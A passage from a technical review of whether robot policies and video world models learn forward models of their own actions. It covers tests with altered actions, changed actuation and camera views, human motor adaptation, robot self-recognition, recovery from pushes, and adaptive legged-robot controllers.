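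Each figure averages five planning runs with a single trained model, and the runs typically varied by 2 to 4 points. Wang and colleagues also tuned the correction separately for each task, so the smaller gains are weak evidence. The correction helped most when the planner had to commit to a single plan instead of replanning. Under that condition, it raised SMWM's success in the strict two-room task from 25.8% to 67.2%, which suggests that replanning had hidden much of the model's inaccuracy.

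In another test with 5% of the training data, SMWM moved the cube successfully in 65.4% of trials under the ordinary scoring. Comparing real actions with random nearby ones raised this to 66.8%, and comparing them with those found by search raised it to 74.0%. Using the particular actions the model gets wrong in training therefore seems to matter.

### Actions that should fail

A larger change to the action should turn a success into a failure. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful actions so that the robot would fail, for example by gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. They tested 12 video model configurations. The six that received the actions as motor commands predicted the failure in only 13% to 49% of cases.

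Training on more successes made the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo worse at predicting failures. After further training on recordings of one humanoid robot, its videos showed the robot completing the commanded task 92% of the time, up from 14%, but its score for predicting failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such a model combines two influences:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p₁(video | scene) × p₂(video | scene, action)

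The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is a weaker adjustment for the action. Suppose the scene alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and a weak grip divides those odds by four. The model then predicts success with a probability of 19/23, or 83%, so it responds to the action, but not enough. Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that their altered actions would fail, and they used vision-language models to judge most of the videos.

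In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried out each altered action to check its outcome. They tested Cosmos Policy's value output, its estimate of how likely the task is to succeed. On LIBERO's goal tasks, the released model gave failing actions an average value of 0.601 and successful ones 0.603. A randomly chosen success had a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

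Xu and colleagues then trained the model on altered actions and their real outcomes. The averages became 0.300 and 0.582, and the model ranked success above failure 74.3% of the time. The robot did not become more successful. In a comparison with 140 failures of each kind, altered demonstrations separated the two averages by 0.124, but fresh failures by the policy separated them by only 0.014. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration shows two actions from the same starting point, although the failures also differed in type and timing.

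These values estimate success at a task, so they don't measure how well Cosmos Policy predicts images. Xu and colleagues tested the images predicted by another model, Ctrl-World, on a real Franka arm. After training on successes alone, Ctrl-World's predicted images for 27 of 30 failing sequences were closer to the image of a success than to the image of the actual failure. Training on altered actions reduced the number to 10.

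Even a model that correctly predicts the effects of unusual actions may not represent them as its own. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video generator to complete videos in which only the robot is visible. The network predicts how objects respond to a new arm movement, and it can also generate a robot that could have caused a given object's movement. They trained it "without any explicit notion of agency". Separate software turns commands into images of the moving arm, so the network learns how the arm's movement affects objects but not how commands move the arm.

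### Changing what a command does

Reactive policies can't take these tests, but experimenters can change the effects of their commands. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, did this with Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT. They altered a simulated arm so that the first camera image stayed the same but the arm responded differently. Cosmos Policy's success on LIBERO's spatial tasks changed as follows:

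| Change to the arm | Policy alone | With Liu and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| Controller three times as stiff | 15% | 96% |
| Downward load of 30 newtons | 9% | 65% |
| Delay of one step | 98% | 98% |
| Delay of two steps | 92% | 99% |

OpenVLA-OFT also did much worse, averaging 63.5% over six such changes compared with 98% on the normal arm.

New images let a policy correct some of these errors. Suppose it always commands the full remaining distance to the cup, and the arm moves g times as far as commanded. Each movement multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − g. If g is 1.2, an arm that starts 10 cm from the cup overshoots by 2 cm, then by 0.4 cm in the other direction. If g is 1.9, it overshoots by 9 cm, then by 8.1 cm. Liu and colleagues measured values of 1.5 to 1.9 for the stiff controller and found that the arm overshot. If g is −1, as when someone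 reverses the control axes, the distance doubles with each movement. The fly with the rotated head circled for a similar reason.

The correction begins with a 30-step test movement before each task. The arm pushes along or around one axis at a time, twice in one direction and twice back. A simple formula describes the movement Δx along each axis:

Δx(t) = k g a(t − δ) + β

Here a is the command, k is the normal movement per unit of command, δ is the delay and β is the drift that a load causes. The pushes cancel out, so without a load the arm should end roughly where it started. If it ends 3 cm lower after 30 steps, the load is pulling it down by 0.1 cm per step. The size and timing of each response then give g and δ. If g is 1.6 and the policy outputs a 2 cm movement, the software commands 1.25 cm.

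This formula is a forward model of the arm, fitted by software outside the policy. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's average from 63.5% to 89.0% without retraining. But using an inaccurate formula can be worse than using none. A version that estimated only g failed every trial that had a delay, because it treated the late response to one push as the response to the opposite push and sometimes reversed the policy's commands.

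These results show that the two policies don't adjust well to a changed arm, but not that they lack a forward model. A forward model learned from the normal arm would make wrong predictions for the altered one, and would help only if the policy detected the errors and changed the model or its own commands.

On a real arm carrying an extra 200 grams, π0.5 placed a cube correctly in 4 of 10 trials. With a fuller version of the method, which also adapts the policy to its camera view, it did so in 8 of 10. This difference could be due to chance.

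Changes to the camera can reduce success even more than changes to how the arm moves. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested eight models with altered set-ups. At one level of severity, average success was 45% with a moved camera, 60% with a turned camera, 75% when commands moved the arm in a rotated direction, and 91% when the arm moved too far or not far enough. This order may depend on how large the benchmark's designers made each change. Moving the camera also makes objects look unfamiliar, so a drop in success can't be attributed solely to the changed link between commands and images.

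Some newer systems learn the link between an action and its effect from recent experience. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes Self-Adaptive VLA, which trains on attempts with deliberately altered hardware. It uses a record of attempts on the current robot to adjust the policy's output without changing its weights. *SyncWorld* (2026) gives a video world model a short recording in which the robot moves one control dimension at a time, which should help with the kind of camera sensitivity that V-JEPA 2-AC showed.

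One test with reversed controls used a general language model instead of a VLA. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to choose every movement of two simulated arms. The model averaged 22.5% success on 42 tasks, more than any of the 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Before each choice, it received a written record of its earlier commands and the distance by which the last movement had missed its target.

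Zhang and colleagues then altered the set-up for eight arrangements of objects the model could already handle. It picked up the right object in all eight when they turned the images upside down, in six when they mirrored the images, and in four when they reversed the control axes. In one successful attempt with reversed axes, it wrote that its estimate of forward and back had been the wrong way round, and referred to the wrist camera's view. This looks like a comparison between a command and its visible effect. But the model had only one attempt per arrangement, and reversing the axes also changed the coordinate limits in its instructions, which may have given it a hint.

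### Prism glasses and after-effects

People adapt when the effects of their actions change. Someone who puts on prism glasses that shift the view to the right first reaches to the right of a target. Their aim improves over repeated attempts, and when they take the glasses off, they miss to the left. Psychologists call this the *after-effect*. It shows that the person was not just aiming left on purpose, since they could have stopped doing that as soon as the glasses came off.

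As a simplified example, suppose the glasses shift the view by 10 cm and each attempt removes a fifth of the remaining error. The person misses by 10 cm, then 8, then 6.4, and after 15 corrections by 0.4 cm. If they then take the glasses off, their next reach lands 9.6 cm to the left of the target.

An after-effect doesn't prove that a forward model has changed, because the brain could have retrained its controller directly from the misses. In 2006 Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer separated these explanations. Participants moved a cursor to a target while a computer rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. Mazzoni and Krakauer told them to aim at a neighbouring target 45 degrees away, so that the cursor would go to the correct one. This worked immediately, but the participants' movements kept adapting, and over further attempts the cursor drifted away from the correct target. The cursor was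 almost on target when the drift began, so the adaptation seems to have come from the difference between where participants aimed and where the cursor went.

The felt position of the hand can also change. *Motor Learning Without Moving* (2018) describes a training method that helps isolate this change. A robot moved each participant's hidden hand along a path that gradually rotated away from the cursor's path. Participants did not command these movements themselves, so they could not relearn the effects of their own commands.

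OpenVLA can't show an after-effect while its weights are fixed. It has no memory, so after any number of attempts with a mirrored camera, it will respond to a normal image exactly as it did before. A policy that keeps a record of its commands and their results could show an after-effect, but no such test of a VLA appears to have been published. A good test would copy Mazzoni and Krakauer's design. The robot would succeed at its task while its commands had unusual effects, and the experimenters would check whether its later commands changed anyway.

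### Robots that recognise their own motion

Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the efference copy may contribute to the sense of controlling one's actions, and that disruptions may lead people to attribute their own actions to something else. Robots can distinguish motion they cause from external motion using much simpler systems than a VLA.

In 2009 Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati described a humanoid robot that learned to recognise its own arm, including in a mirror, without knowing what the arm looked like. After experimenting with its arm for four minutes, the robot compared three explanations of when each object in view moved: the object was part of the robot, another living thing, or inanimate. It used the full history of the object's movements and of its own motor commands.

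Suppose the robot moves its arm at half of all moments, chosen at random. If an object is part of the robot, it should move or stay still as commanded at, say, 90% of moments. An object that moves independently would match the commands at 50% of them. After ten matches in a row, the evidence favours "self" by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

In 20 experiments, the robot reliably recognised its mirror image and classified a nearby person as another living thing. If it had seen a person move independently for as little as five seconds, and the person then copied its movements for a minute, it still classified them correctly afterwards.

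In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body. It made a movement, measured how its body tilted, and built several candidate models that could explain the result. It then chose movements for which these models made different predictions, so that each new measurement ruled some of them out. The robot used the best model to find a way to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found another way to walk.

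Gold and Scassellati's robot predicted little more than whether something would move, but it used that prediction in perception, as AE-2 requires. Bongard and colleagues' robot detected that its commands had new effects and changed its model to match. Both robots chose the movements they learned from and could relate each result to the command that preceded it.

OpenVLA can do neither. It may recognise a robot arm by its appearance, but if it saw two identical arms, it could not tell from their movements which one it was controlling.

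## Recovery from disturbances as evidence

A robot arm that is shoved off course can still reach a cup without predicting anything, because each new image shows where the cup is now. Its recovery therefore doesn't prove that it predicted where its movement would take it. How strongly a recovery suggests prediction depends largely on how late the robot's sensory information arrives.

### Correcting a push with and without a model

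Let x(t) be the distance in centimetres between a gripper and its target at step t, and let u(t) be the movement that the controller commands:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The simplest controller senses an error x(t) and moves against it by u(t) = −k x(t), where k is the *gain*. The error at the next step is (1 − k) x(t). With k = 0.5, a 10 cm push leaves an error of 5 cm after one step, 2.5 cm after two, and so on. Any gain between 0 and 2 eventually corrects a push of any size, and the controller contains only the number k.

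If sensing lags by d steps, the controller has to act on x(t − d). It then keeps correcting errors that its earlier commands have already removed, and if the gain is too high, each overshoot is larger than the last. To be stable, the gain has to stay below

2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

This limit is 2 without a lag, 1 with a lag of one step and about 0.62 with a lag of two. The controller can avoid the problem by adding the effects of commands it has sent but can't yet see:

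x̂(t) = x(t−d) + u(t−d) + … + u(t−1)

As long as nothing else moves the gripper, x̂(t) equals the true error, so the rule u(t) = −k x̂(t) is stable for gains up to 2 again, whatever the lag. The sum is a small forward model, much like the roll-forward in VLASH. The table shows the error in centimetres after a 10 cm push, with a lag of two steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
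| Plain feedback, k = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Plain feedback, k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| With the commands added, k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No controller can respond before step 2, when the push becomes visible. After that, the controller with a forward model recovers in one movement, while a controller that uses only feedback is either slow or unstable. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of a forward model, but fast recovery despite a long lag is stronger evidence.

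Even fast recovery isn't conclusive, because a controller could make one full correction and then wait to see the result, roughly as a policy does when it executes action chunks open-loop. In the example, this controller would also be back on target at step 3. A second push would distinguish it from the controller that counts its commands. If the gripper moves another 5 cm away one step after the first push, the controller that counts its commands is on target at step 4, and the one that waits is on target at step 6.

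A system can also recover quickly because its lag is short. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a policy for handling moving objects that is kept to 0.4 billion parameters so that the scene changes less while it computes. Zhang and Deng report that in people, the spinal stretch reflex pushes a displaced limb back within about 30 milliseconds, before the brain responds. A robot's joint controllers can do something similar in the middle of a chunk. If the policy commands absolute positions, the controllers pull a shoved arm back to the commanded path. But if it commands relative movements, the push shifts every later target in the chunk, and the error remains until the policy takes in a new image. An experimenter who saw only the recovery under absolute commands might wrongly credit the policy.

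### Unfamiliar starting positions and views

The most widely used robustness test for VLAs doesn't push the robot at all. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks by changing one of seven factors:

- Robot starting state: the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- Camera viewpoint: the external camera is up to twice as far away, in another position around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees.
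- Object layout: there are extra objects, or the target object has moved.
- Instruction: the wording is longer, less direct or requires more reasoning.
- Lighting: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows differ.
- Background: the table or the surroundings have a different texture.
- Sensor noise: the images are blurred or otherwise degraded.

Each change is already in place when the attempt begins. The test is still relevant to recovery, because a push can leave the arm in a position that demonstrators never visited. In the standard version of the test, as *DIVA* (2026) explains, policies train only on the original demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent:

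| Policy | Original tasks | Starting state | Camera | Layout | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 21.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
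| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 27.9 | 0.1 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens. WorldVLA's training includes world modelling, which did not make it robust. It has no wrist camera, however, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one also scored only 10.4% when the external camera moved.

Newer policies do much better, but the same two factors, new starting states and new camera views, remain difficult. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% and 69.7% on them, respectively, for a policy that expresses movements relative to a local frame inferred from its observations. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 scored 60.8% and 65.7%, compared with 94.9% for lighting. *RoboSeed* notes that the factors differ in difficulty, so such gaps don't establish what causes the failures. Some WAMs are also fairly robust. Simple-WAM, for example,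 scored 79.5% across all seven factors.

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting states. This may be because a new view mostly requires the policy to recognise a familiar situation, whereas a new starting state requires movements it has rarely or never produced.

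Moving the target object also hurt performance much more than adding other objects. Fei and colleagues conclude that some policies follow a memorised path instead of relying on visual feedback. The simple controller u = −kx works at every distance from the target, but these policies seem to have learned corrections only near the positions that demonstrators visited. Their failures reveal gaps in ordinary feedback, but a forward model learned from the same recordings could have the same gaps, so the failures don't show that the policies lack one.

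### Teaching a policy to recover

Developers can fill these gaps with training data that includes mistakes and corrections. Such data could also weaken the main argument against PaLM-E, that its training never exposed it to the effects of its own outputs, but this depends on whether the model itself caused the mistakes.

DART, introduced by Michael Laskey and colleagues in 2017, adds random noise to the demonstrator's movements. If the noise moves the gripper 3 cm off course, the recording shows how the person brings it back. The policy never acts during data collection, so it isn't exposed to its own outputs. Recordings of the movements actually made would be good data for learning what actions do, as Gaggar and colleagues found with similar noise, but behaviour cloning trains the policy only to reproduce the person's corrections.

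In *human-gated DAgger*, the policy controls the robot while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The policy then learns from situations that its own outputs led to, which partly answers the objection to PaLM-E. However, training still only compares its outputs with the person's corrections. A policy without memory also never receives the command that caused the mistake.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, went further by training a VLA on its own attempts, in addition to demonstrations and human corrections. Their method, Recap, has three steps, which they can repeat:

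1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person also steps in to correct mistakes.
2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict from the current observation and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra line of text stating whether each action had a positive or negative *advantage*.

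The advantage measures whether things went better than expected:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(later observation) − V(current observation)

The robot loses one point per step, so V is minus the expected number of remaining steps. If the value function first predicts 100 more steps for folding a shirt, then predicts 30 more after the robot has worked for 50, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20. If the shirt slips and the new prediction is 90, the advantage is −40. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and human corrections always count as positive. When the robot is working, the text input always labels the advantage as positive, to prompt the policy for the kind of action that led to better results.

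Adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled how many espressos and varied laundry items it completed per hour, and roughly halved its failures. In a test closer to a disturbance, Amin and colleagues laid a shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

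Unlike PaLM-E, π∗0.6 does learn from what its own outputs caused. By Bayes' rule, its training even gives it a kind of prediction that depends on the action. Write I for the event that an action has a positive advantage. Then

p(I | o, l, a) = p(I | o, l) × p(a | o, l, I) / p(a | o, l)

The policy learns both distributions in the fraction because training sometimes omits the line about the advantage. Comparing them shows how much an action changes the chance of a better-than-expected result. But this predicts success, much as AdA predicts reward, so it doesn't meet the requirement in AE-2's second question.

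π∗0.6 also improves only between rounds of data collection. While it works, it is a reactive policy with no record of its commands. It may recover very well from a slipping shirt, but because it has practised from similar positions and not because it detected that its last command had gone wrong.

### Legged robots that infer what has changed

Some walking robots use their past commands to interpret a disturbance. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (RMA) for a four-legged A1 robot without a camera. The method relies on the difference between commanded and actual movement, which depends on conditions the robot can't sense directly, such as its load or the friction of the ground.

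If the controller commands a knee to turn 10 degrees and the knee turns only 6, a heavy load or a weak motor could be the cause. The joint reading alone doesn't reveal the problem, because the same movement would be normal if the command had been 6 degrees.

Kumar and colleagues trained the system in simulation in two stages. First, they trained a walking policy by reinforcement learning, with access to 17 numbers describing the true conditions, including the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder compressed these into a code, z, of eight numbers. Then a second network, the *adaptation module*, learned to estimate z from the last half second of joint readings, other body readings and commands. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to choose joint positions 100 times a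 second.

During the second stage, the simulated robot walked using the module's own estimates. These were poor at first, so the robot stumbled, and the module learned to estimate z from stumbling as well as from smooth walking. Unlike PaLM-E, the module was trained on the system's own commands and the readings that resulted from them.

In simulation, with conditions that changed during each trial, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the adaptation module, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% when given the true z instead of the module's estimate. The real robot, with plastic over its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one run, two components of the estimated z changed when the feet began to slip and did not return to their earlier values while the ground remained slippery, even though the robot had recovered its normal rhythm. This adaptation takes less than a second and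 leaves the weights fixed, whereas DayDreamer's A1 needed ten minutes of further training to cope with pushes.

The module doesn't output an expected sensation, so by the definition used here it isn't a forward model. It is still closer to modelling an output-input contingency than anything in OpenVLA or π∗0.6, because its estimate describes how commands currently turn into movement. An ideal estimate would satisfy

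p(z | history) ∝ p(z) × Π p(x(t+1) | x(t), a(t), z)

where x stands for the body readings, a for the commands, and Π for a product over the recent steps. Each factor is a forward model of the body under one possible set of conditions, so the best estimate depends on which of these models explains the recent readings best. The module learns a direct shortcut from the history to z and may not compute the factors at all. It might even ignore the commands where the readings alone, such as a sagging body, reveal the load. As with DayDreamer's encoder, false commands would show how much it relies on them.

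### From RMA to explicit prediction

Li, Ai and colleagues applied the same idea to changes in the robot's own body. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a network estimates the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk from 0.4 seconds of commands and readings. They tested it on a real robot, with ten trials per condition, and compared it with the same walking policy using a fixed description of an undamaged, unloaded body:

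| Change to the robot | Successes with the fixed description | Successes with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 3 | 7 |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0 | 5 |

Because the walking policy was identical in both cases, the difference shows that the policy uses the estimate to control the robot. With the leg limited to 30%, the robot changed its gait and used that leg as a crutch.

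*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) used a network with a much longer memory, up to about 18 seconds, and did not train it to estimate an explicit description of the body. The network trained on randomly generated robots, and its memory continued across falls. It then controlled real robots it had never encountered. When the researchers locked one robot's knee, the robot walked on its other three legs. When they locked another robot's wheels, that robot switched to walking. Over the first five seconds, the network's internal activity separated into clusters for different bodies. These clusters show that the network identifies the kind of body it controls, but not that it predicts the effect of each command.

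In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), adding one earlier set of body readings to the current one brought the largest improvement in coping with a failed joint, and longer histories added little. OpenVLA receives no earlier observations.

Unlike RMA, Any2Track is trained to predict future states. In *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to summarise the last 79 steps of a humanoid robot's states and commands. A second network, the forward model, had to predict the next 20 states from this summary, the current state and the commands, so the summary was useful only if it captured how commands were currently affecting the body. A control network used the summary to adjust the robot's movements, and the real robot kept following human motions while people pulled it with a rope and kicked it. The forward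 model shaped the summary during training, but the control network received only the summary, not the predicted states.

In LocoWM, the prediction itself affects the movement. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LocoWM*, built it for a robot with wheeled legs that has to keep loose objects on a tray on its back. At each step it does the following:

1. A walking policy proposes a command.
2. A forward model takes that command and the recent history, and predicts the body's tilt, rotation and acceleration over the next few steps.
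3. A third network uses the prediction to compute a correction, and the robot carries out the sum of the command and the correction.

In tests that included pushes, Zhao and colleagues compared LocoWM with a version that received an estimate of the body's current state instead of a forecast. The forecast raised success by up to 29.6 percentage points and reduced the error in sideways tilt by up to 91.8%. LocoWM doesn't search through candidate commands, so its use of the forecast is motor control in Butlin and colleagues' sense, not planning.

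As with PredVLA, the forward model could learn to ignore the command, because the walking policy computes it from the same history that the model receives. The exception is where random exploration during training made the command vary. The model also forecasts what would happen if the walking policy continued without corrections. Because the robot then carries out a corrected command, a mismatch between the forecast and the next readings could come from either a push or the correction.

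VLAs are beginning to use similar histories. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA that receives recent observation-action pairs from the current attempt so it can adapt without changing its weights. The report warns that such a network can fall back on copying its past actions, which is the copycat problem again. RMA largely avoids this problem because its policy learns from rewards instead of a demonstrator's next action, and its adaptation module is trained to output the hidden conditions. Simulators make both kinds of training easier for walking because they can supply the true friction and load at every step. Recordings of people steering a robot arm usually don't include such labels.
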